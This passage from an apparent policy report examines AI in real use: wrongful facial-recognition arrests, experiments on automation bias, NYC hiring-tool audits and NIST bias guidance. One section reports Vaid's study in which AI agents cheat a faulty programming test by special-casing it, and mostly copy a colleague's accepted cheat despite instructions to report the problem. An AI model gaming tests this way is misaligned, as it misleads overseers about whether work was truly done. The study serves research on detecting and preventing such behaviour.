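These are rules for police work, and an engineering committee would have lacked both the knowledge and the authority to write most of them. The exception is image quality, where the directive requires examiners to reject an "unsuitable" image but gives no minimum resolution, so two examiners could reasonably disagree about the same still. A technical standard could set that minimum, provided someone first tested how accuracy falls as faces get smaller.

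### Arrests since, and the limits of a warning

In May 2023, King counted five documented wrongful arrests, all of Black men. By August 2024, Biometric Update was reporting seven, six of them of Black people. The newest count, in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), is "over a dozen". The true number is probably higher, because a case usually becomes public only if the person sues or a journalist finds it. No one can calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to the right person. Detroit's new rules require weekly reports of searches and leads, which would supply part of that information for one city.

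One recent case resembles Williams's but had worse consequences. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

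A rule that a match is "only a lead" does not seem to prevent wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Maryland observed in 2024 that police had received that warning in most known cases. Before the settlement, Detroit adopted a similar policy that required three sign-offs, but Metro Times reports that two more residents were victims of faulty matches under the newer policies. Experiments on how people rely on AI advice may help explain why the warning has so little effect. The settlement goes further by specifying what other evidence police need before they can act.

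Courts elsewhere are beginning to enforce that requirement. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

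The ruling lets the case proceed without deciding whether the detective is liable, so an officer who ignores such a policy may have to defend doing so in court. In Detroit, officers can now be dismissed for breaking the facial recognition rules, and the federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

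## Experiments on AI in use: what testing a model alone misses

Police officers have arrested innocent people even after a written warning that a facial recognition match was only a lead. Such cases cannot show how often people rely on a wrong result, because nobody sees the same officer handle the same case without the software. Experiments can measure this, because researchers who know the right answer to each case can compare what a system recommends, what people decide alone, and what people decide with the system's help.

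### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the tendency to how people divide their attention. For example, a nurse with six things to watch will spend less time on the one that a machine already monitors. If that explanation is right, a reminder to be careful will do little, because it does not give the nurse more time.

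Selective adherence means following advice that matches one's existing beliefs and overriding advice that does not. A recruiter who prefers German applicants might accept a tool's recommendation of a German but find reasons to reject one of an Italian. Some people also distrust algorithms in general and ignore good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

These habits weaken human oversight, in which a person can check, correct or overrule a system's output. Automation bias may lead an overseer to miss any kind of error. An overseer who adheres selectively will catch some errors but miss those that match their own prejudices, and may replace fair recommendations with unfair ones.

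### Recruiters and bankers who could see the bias

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants" (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

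The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality alongside age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually performed.

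The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many pluses or minuses each applicant got for gender and nationality. The professionals were still just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not for Germans, while the generic model led them to favour men and Germans.

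They did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a slight influence on hundreds of people in the same direction can still change who gets hired, and here it was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

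The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But their preferences affected their choices as strongly without AI as with it. A simpler explanation is that the model and the person's prejudice influence the choice separately. Someone whose prejudice points the same way as the model will agree with it more often, without deciding when to follow it.

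An ordinary bias test would have flagged the generic model as biased, since gender was a heavily weighted input. But no test of the fair model would have found the remaining preference for Germans, because it came from the professionals. In its summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The experiment was a game with a few euros at stake. Real recruiters may be more careful because they face discrimination law, or less careful because they have hundreds of applications to review. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

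### Patients who leave out the important symptom

Members of the public face a harder task than the recruiters, because they have to describe the case to the system themselves. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, 1,298 participants were given brief descriptions of common medical problems and asked to work out what was wrong and what to do. The main result, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), was that chatbots tested alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same chatbots identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

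Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* describes an experiment in which people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. About 45% of them chose the right course of action, no better than a control group using internet search engines. Participants often did not give the chatbot all the relevant information. A benchmark that supplies every relevant fact in the question cannot detect this problem.

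All three models are now old, and their successors are much more capable. One of the Oxford researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. No one seems to have repeated the full experiment with members of the public and models from 2026, so nobody knows how much of the gap is left.

Tests with scripted patients suggest that models can give advice before asking for important information. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three recent models on four invented cases. One patient first wrote only that he was throwing up and suspected food poisoning. He later said that he had diabetes, had skipped his insulin and was breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening emergency. None of the models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Across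 all four cases, nine of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced that number from nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models and found a similar weakness. When a description had too little detail to judge, models often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more.

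The form of a test can also change its result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on the same 60 cases in different formats. Overall accuracy was 82% with the original structured prompts and 79% with natural-language cases and free-text answers, but the share of emergencies that the models treated as less urgent rose from 17% to 50%. That comparison rests on only four emergency cases, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, if a standard set a pass mark without specifying the format, a developer could choose the easier one.

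Medical students do much better with chatbots than the general public does. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 medical students with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The students probably knew which details mattered. The same chatbot may therefore be acceptable for medical students but not for the general public.

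### Doctors with a second opinion

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that models often outperform physicians on benchmarks without measurable benefits in live care. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials, none of which showed that doctors with AI reliably did better than AI alone, even though doctors can describe a case properly. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the next, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors made better diagnoses with AI.

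Averages like these hide two opposite effects, because advice can correct a doctor's mistake or talk a doctor out of a correct answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI tool's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Out of 736 decisions, the physicians got 521 right alone and 608 right with the tool:

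521 + 110 mistakes corrected − 23 correct answers abandoned = 608

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures imply that the tool alone was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians had assessed, so the physicians might have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

The tool's wrong answers were more dangerous when they looked well supported. When a physician was right and the tool was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the tool's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only eight of 23 where a source did. Citations are a common remedy for unreliable AI, and they also helped physicians accept correct advice. But a standard that only required a system to cite sources could make its occasional errors more persuasive.

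The measured rate of automation bias depends on which decisions are counted. Chanda and colleagues recorded 17 cases in which a physician gave up a correct answer for the tool's wrong one. These made up 2% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 decisions in which this could have happened. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, reported a rate of 7% across 560 AI-supported assessments. Wrong advice led the pathologists to abandon 38 correct assessments, while correct advice led them to fix 29 wrong ones. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

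The order of work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies that found clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

### A warning light in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit, but the officers still make every decision. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the officer to read and acknowledge a warning before continuing.

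Korom and colleagues randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in the background and logged the warnings it would have shown. The study compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Independent physicians graded a sample of the notes without knowing who had used AI.

In the first month, officers received training but little further encouragement, and many didn't fix the problems that had triggered red warnings. Penda then appointed colleagues as champions, offered personal coaching and showed each officer how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

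| Reduction in errors compared with officers without the tool | First month | After active promotion |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The model stayed the same throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted these differences. But coaching may not explain all the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and officers had time to get used to it. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

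Better notes might not make patients healthier. Four days after the first study ended, a team that included three of its authors began a randomised trial of nearly the same tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports results for 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

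Officers in this trial received no extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice in 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Failure to follow sound advice was a bigger problem among these officers than excessive trust in the tool.

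### AI agents that copy a colleague's cheating

An ordinary test leaves out the other AI agents a system may work with, as well as the people and rules around it. Companies increasingly run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools, in teams whose members read each other's work. Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined how this affects agents' behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

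Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. For example, a test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, and an agent could cheat by writing code that adds correctly except when the input is 2 + 2. The instructions prohibited such cheating and required agents to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their colleagues' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among them, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheating submission that the automatic check had accepted.

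A single sentence could also change how an agent working alone behaved. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Among 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given that sentence, four cheated. A developer could therefore test a model alone, report the result honestly and still not know how the model would behave under a customer's instructions.

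Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents took acceptance as permission. The record also showed them how to pass a test that every correct solution failed, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. A colleague's warning helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

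These results come mostly from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. In most of the experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread to 30% of agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

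This gives defenders of technical standards some encouragement. A laboratory can easily repeat the team test, which distinguishes models that might look equally honest when tested alone. One of Vaid's proposed remedies is also purely technical. Under it, the system would mark work as accepted only after the work passes hidden tests.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the job the policies give them. He argues that the policies can also cause harm, because they let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. If someone gets hurt, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer for missing the mistake. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes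 the reviewer's position.

Green's argument is partly about working conditions. He notes that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). An official with three minutes per file cannot investigate it but still signs it.

The main reply is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other part of a system. Penda's clinical officers resolved more warnings after the company changed how it introduced the tool. Detroit's rules on what evidence police need besides a match are also designed oversight.

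Even a warning can sometimes help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease with help from an AI, and those warned about its errors picked up less of its bias. But a warning made no difference to how closely the recruiters and bankers followed the model, possibly because they earned more by following it. The student experiment was also small and involved no real patients, so it is weak evidence that a warning would protect anyone in a busy office.

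The reply refutes the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but it does not justify a policy that merely assumes they can. Both sides can agree on testing the overseers, since Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan.

They would still disagree about a system that is overseen well but serves a bad purpose. If a test had shown that Amsterdam's employees caught nearly all of Smart Check's mistakes, the Participation Council would still have objected to screening every applicant, and the result would have made its objection easier to dismiss.

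### What a standard for oversight would have to measure

A standard for human oversight would have to measure how well people and the system perform together where the organisation intends to use it. A written procedure, a training certificate and an override button do not show whether anyone notices a mistake. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), but a developer would still need a method for measuring it.

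The two rates that Chanda and colleagues used are a good start. The first is how often people adopt correct advice when they would have been wrong, and the second is how often they resist wrong advice when they would have been right. Suppose a person working alone gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the person's. The table shows how many cases the person and the tool would get right together.

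| How people use the advice | Tool is right 85% of the time | Tool is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt 20% of correct advice, resist 95% of wrong advice | 746 | 755 |
| Adopt 64% of correct advice, resist 65% of wrong advice | 826 | 870 |
| Always follow the tool | 850 | 950 |

When people ignore most of a tool's advice, a much better tool adds only nine correct decisions, while better use of the existing tool could add 80. A developer who tested only the tool would miss this and work on improving the tool rather than how people use it.

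If average accuracy were all that mattered, the bottom row would be a reason for the organisation to remove the person. Oversight is justified only if it catches particular mistakes, such as discrimination or a rare but fatal error, so the standard should require the organisation to name those mistakes in advance and count how many the overseers catch. It should also require separate results for each group of people affected, since an overseer's own prejudices can cancel out the benefit of a fair model.

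Rare mistakes are hard to count. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer checks 40 cases a day, the reviewer will see about two errors a week. An organisation can collect data faster by planting known errors among ordinary cases in a simulation. It should keep these errors fairly infrequent, because reviewers who expect frequent errors will pay more attention than they do at work. The test should also reproduce the normal workload, the instructions and whatever the organisation rewards. For AI agents working in teams, it should include the shared records the agents will read.

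An organisation can test AI in use for less than these large studies cost, because much of their expense came from seeking general conclusions, and an organisation needs to know only about its own staff and system. The Joint Research Centre needed more than 1,400 professionals for one experiment, and the models in the Oxford study were out of date soon after its results appeared. Few companies could afford to repeat work on that scale after each update. Penda, by contrast, counted unresolved warnings using records it already kept. NIST has included field testing in one of its evaluation programmes, and shared methods of this kind would reduce the cost further.

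Measures that are easy to collect can still mislead. The number of unresolved warnings would fall if officers learned to clear them without helping the patient, so someone has to check a sample of decisions independently. Health outcomes would be better evidence, but a single clinic cannot enrol 139,000 people to measure them.

Like other measurement standards, this one would leave others to decide how many missed errors are acceptable. But the standard can by itself stop an organisation from claiming credit for oversight that does not work. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the organisation should have to assess the system's risks as though no one were checking it.

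## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires many employers that screen job applicants with AI to have an outside auditor compare the results for different groups every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditors normally work from records of real hiring, not from an experiment. The city also chose the fairness measure, a choice no technical test could have made in the COMPAS dispute. But few employers have published audits, and it is often hard to tell from an audit how the employer treats its applicants.

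### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) defines as tools that use machine learning or similar techniques and substantially assist or replace a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer needs an audit even if it uses such a tool only to decide whom to interview, but not if it uses the tool only to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

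Whether a hiring tool needs an audit depends on how the city defines "substantially". Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool needs one only if the employer considers nothing but its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a bank and an insurer rank applicants with the same program. The bank needs an audit if it bases 60% of each applicant's mark on the ranking, but the insurer does not if it bases 30% on the ranking, 40% on an interview and 30% on a written test.

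A covered employer may not use a tool unless the tool has been audited within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough, and the employer does not have to offer another way to apply.

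The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, and the client chooses and pays them. Companies seeking certification of how they manage AI also choose and pay their auditors.

### The impact ratio

Auditors must calculate an impact ratio for each group:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group**

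If an employer selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American employment regulators have used, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to investigate further.

Local Law 144 in effect makes a measurement standard legally binding, but it sets no minimum impact ratio. In one example from the city's rules, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

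Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The combinations can reveal a disparity that the broader categories hide, but some of these groups are very small. In another of the city's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The employer selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

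The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate. This prevents some false alarms, but it can leave the same small groups without a ratio every year. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

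### What pooled data can hide

An audit can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose employers X and Y each have 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Employer Y | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

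The rules would allow X to publish the pooled ratio of 1.0. An employer that already uses a tool may rely on pooled data if it has given the auditor its own records, and one that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' records. Under the city's guidance, the employers need not have hired for the same type of job, so an audit could combine data on warehouse workers and lawyers.

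Pooling can also create a false alarm. Suppose one employer selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and each selects men and women at the same rate. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. The impact ratio is 0.43, although neither employer favoured men.

Pooling is allowed for good reason, since an employer with 30 applicants a year cannot get a reliable ratio from its own records. But readers often cannot see what went into the pool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several employers had posted identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, possibly because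 the auditor had pooled their data.

### What else the ratio misses

Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But employers set their own cut-offs, often far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

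Missing data can also change the result. Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors guess. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. In a similar worst-case calculation, which assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. That assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

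When there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and the city sets no quality requirements for it. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result on average, so these audits could not have detected bias in the tool.

Even an audit with perfect data covers only race, ethnicity and sex. Wright and colleagues mention a 2023 settlement over hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants. That software could have had an impact ratio of 1.0 for race or sex while discriminating by age.

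The omission of disability is harder to fix, because adding disabled applicants to the table as another group would not be enough. NIST's guidance on bias, SP 1270, warns that a tool can produce equal results for groups and still wrongly screen out a person with a disability. For example, a tool that scores recorded interviews partly on fluency of speech could select 40% of both disabled and non-disabled applicants, yet reject a capable accountant because she stutters. The employer would need to find out whether fluent speech matters for the job and offer her another way to show her ability.

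The ratio also does not measure whether a tool chooses people who can do the work. An employer that picked by lottery from a large pool of applicants would have ratios close to 1.0.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for jobs. Wright and colleagues had randomly sampled 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

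They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, it might not use such a tool, or it might have decided that its tool is not covered. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or kept it private. Employers are allowed to send notices by email, which the students would not have received because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a public audit has broken the law or falls outside it.

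Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give more weight to other factors than to the tool, and it does not have to prove this. Such proof would be useful because the experiments on human oversight show that a tool can influence even people who think they are exercising their own judgement.

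### Why an employer might keep its audit private

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues therefore suspect that employers publish mainly favourable results. In the reports they collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools, perhaps most, violated that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

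Employers do publish some bad results, however. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the earlier figure because a single audit contains many ratios, and nine low ones could be spread over as many as nine reports. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race, by itself or combined with sex.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

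In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their post appeared on the blog of DCI, a consultancy that conducts these bias audits. Even a working hotline would have missed many breaches, because the department asks people who complain to name the tool, and an applicant who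 received no notice may not know that the employer used one.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with auditor independence and data quality. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not have found an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

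In its response, the city said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, given how the department had chosen the 32 companies. The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them.

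The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. A lack of resources is now much less of an excuse, but the department will still need a way to find employers that have decided the law does not cover them.

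### What a narrow audit achieves

Defenders of the law can say that outsiders had almost no figures on these tools before, and now have a public collection covering 116 audits. Researchers discovered the random test data because auditors have to explain where their data came from. The law has also created a market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, whose experience could be useful under a stricter law.

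The requirement may also change what employers do before anyone reads the audit. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants is unknown, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

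The main danger is that the audits give false reassurance. When the law took effect, some news reports said that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

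The audits seem worth having as a source of evidence, as long as no one treats them as certificates of fairness. A regulator could use a low ratio to decide where to look first, though an applicant choosing between two employers would learn little from the audits.

### Which faults a better standard could repair

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A technical standard could fill much of this gap. It could require auditors to report the employer's own ratio beside the pooled one, use the employer's cut-off, and show how far missing data could change the result. It could also specify how to calculate impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, which is impossible under the city's definition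 if auditors compare each group with the most selected one.

To change which employers need an audit, the city would have to amend the law or its rules, not just improve the metric. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions, but two applicants ranked by the same program would have the same protection. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool, so that investigators would at least not have to search hundreds of websites.

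The incentive to hide bad results is harder to remove. Lawmakers could bar people from using published audits against employers in court, but victims of discrimination would then lose useful evidence. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum impact ratio, as Wright and colleagues propose. This would keep the worst tools out of use, but it would need exceptions for small groups, where one more job offer can decide whether an employer passes, and for tests that are necessary for the job, which American law already permits.

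The department checks whether an audit exists, while the city's Commission on Human Rights takes complaints about discrimination. Illinois, by contrast, uses one law for both disclosure and discrimination. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required notice of AI use and prohibited discriminatory uses in employment, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Improving only the metric could even reduce the number of published audits. If employer X had to publish its own ratio of 0.6 instead of the pooled 1.0, its lawyers might advise it to give interviews slightly more weight than the tool's score. X could then keep using the same tool without needing an audit.

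## NIST's bias guidance and risk framework: writing context into a voluntary standard

New York City requires employers to publish one narrow calculation, while NIST's guidance on bias is voluntary and much broader. It covers everything from the first idea for an AI system to the pay and promotion of the people who run it. Although NIST specialises in measurement, its researchers accepted most of the socio-technical argument and tried to turn it into instructions.

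### From the 2021 draft to the final guidance

The guidance began as a 30-page draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 313 books, articles and reports. NIST collected public comments on the draft until September 2021. The final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), is 86 pages long and is better known as SP 1270.

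In the draft of SP 1270, NIST already urged developers to consider the social system around a tool and ask whether technology could solve the problem at all. But it described accuracy, privacy, safety and the other qualities of trustworthy AI as "technical characteristics". The final version has nearly the same list under the heading "technical and socio-technical characteristics". NIST also added long sections on human behaviour and governance, and one on discrimination law prompted by public comments. In NIST's announcement, Reva Schwartz, who led the work, said the main change was a new emphasis on the society in which people use AI. FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard* describes SP 1270 as the first NIST document to treat AI systems consistently as socio-technical.

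In the draft, Schwartz and colleagues objected to tackling bias one use at a time, because AI has too many uses for that to work. The final version stresses that bias depends on context, but still calls for techniques that apply in any industry. A hospital and a landlord can both ask who might suffer from a wrong prediction, but their answers will differ, and so will the number of wrong predictions they can accept. Guidance written for both therefore can't specify either.

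### Three categories of bias

Schwartz and colleagues sort bias into three categories.

Systemic bias occurs when an institution's ordinary rules and habits favour some groups over others, even if nobody there is prejudiced. A landlord who accepts only tenants with ten years of credit history will turn away most recent immigrants, although the rule does not mention birthplace.

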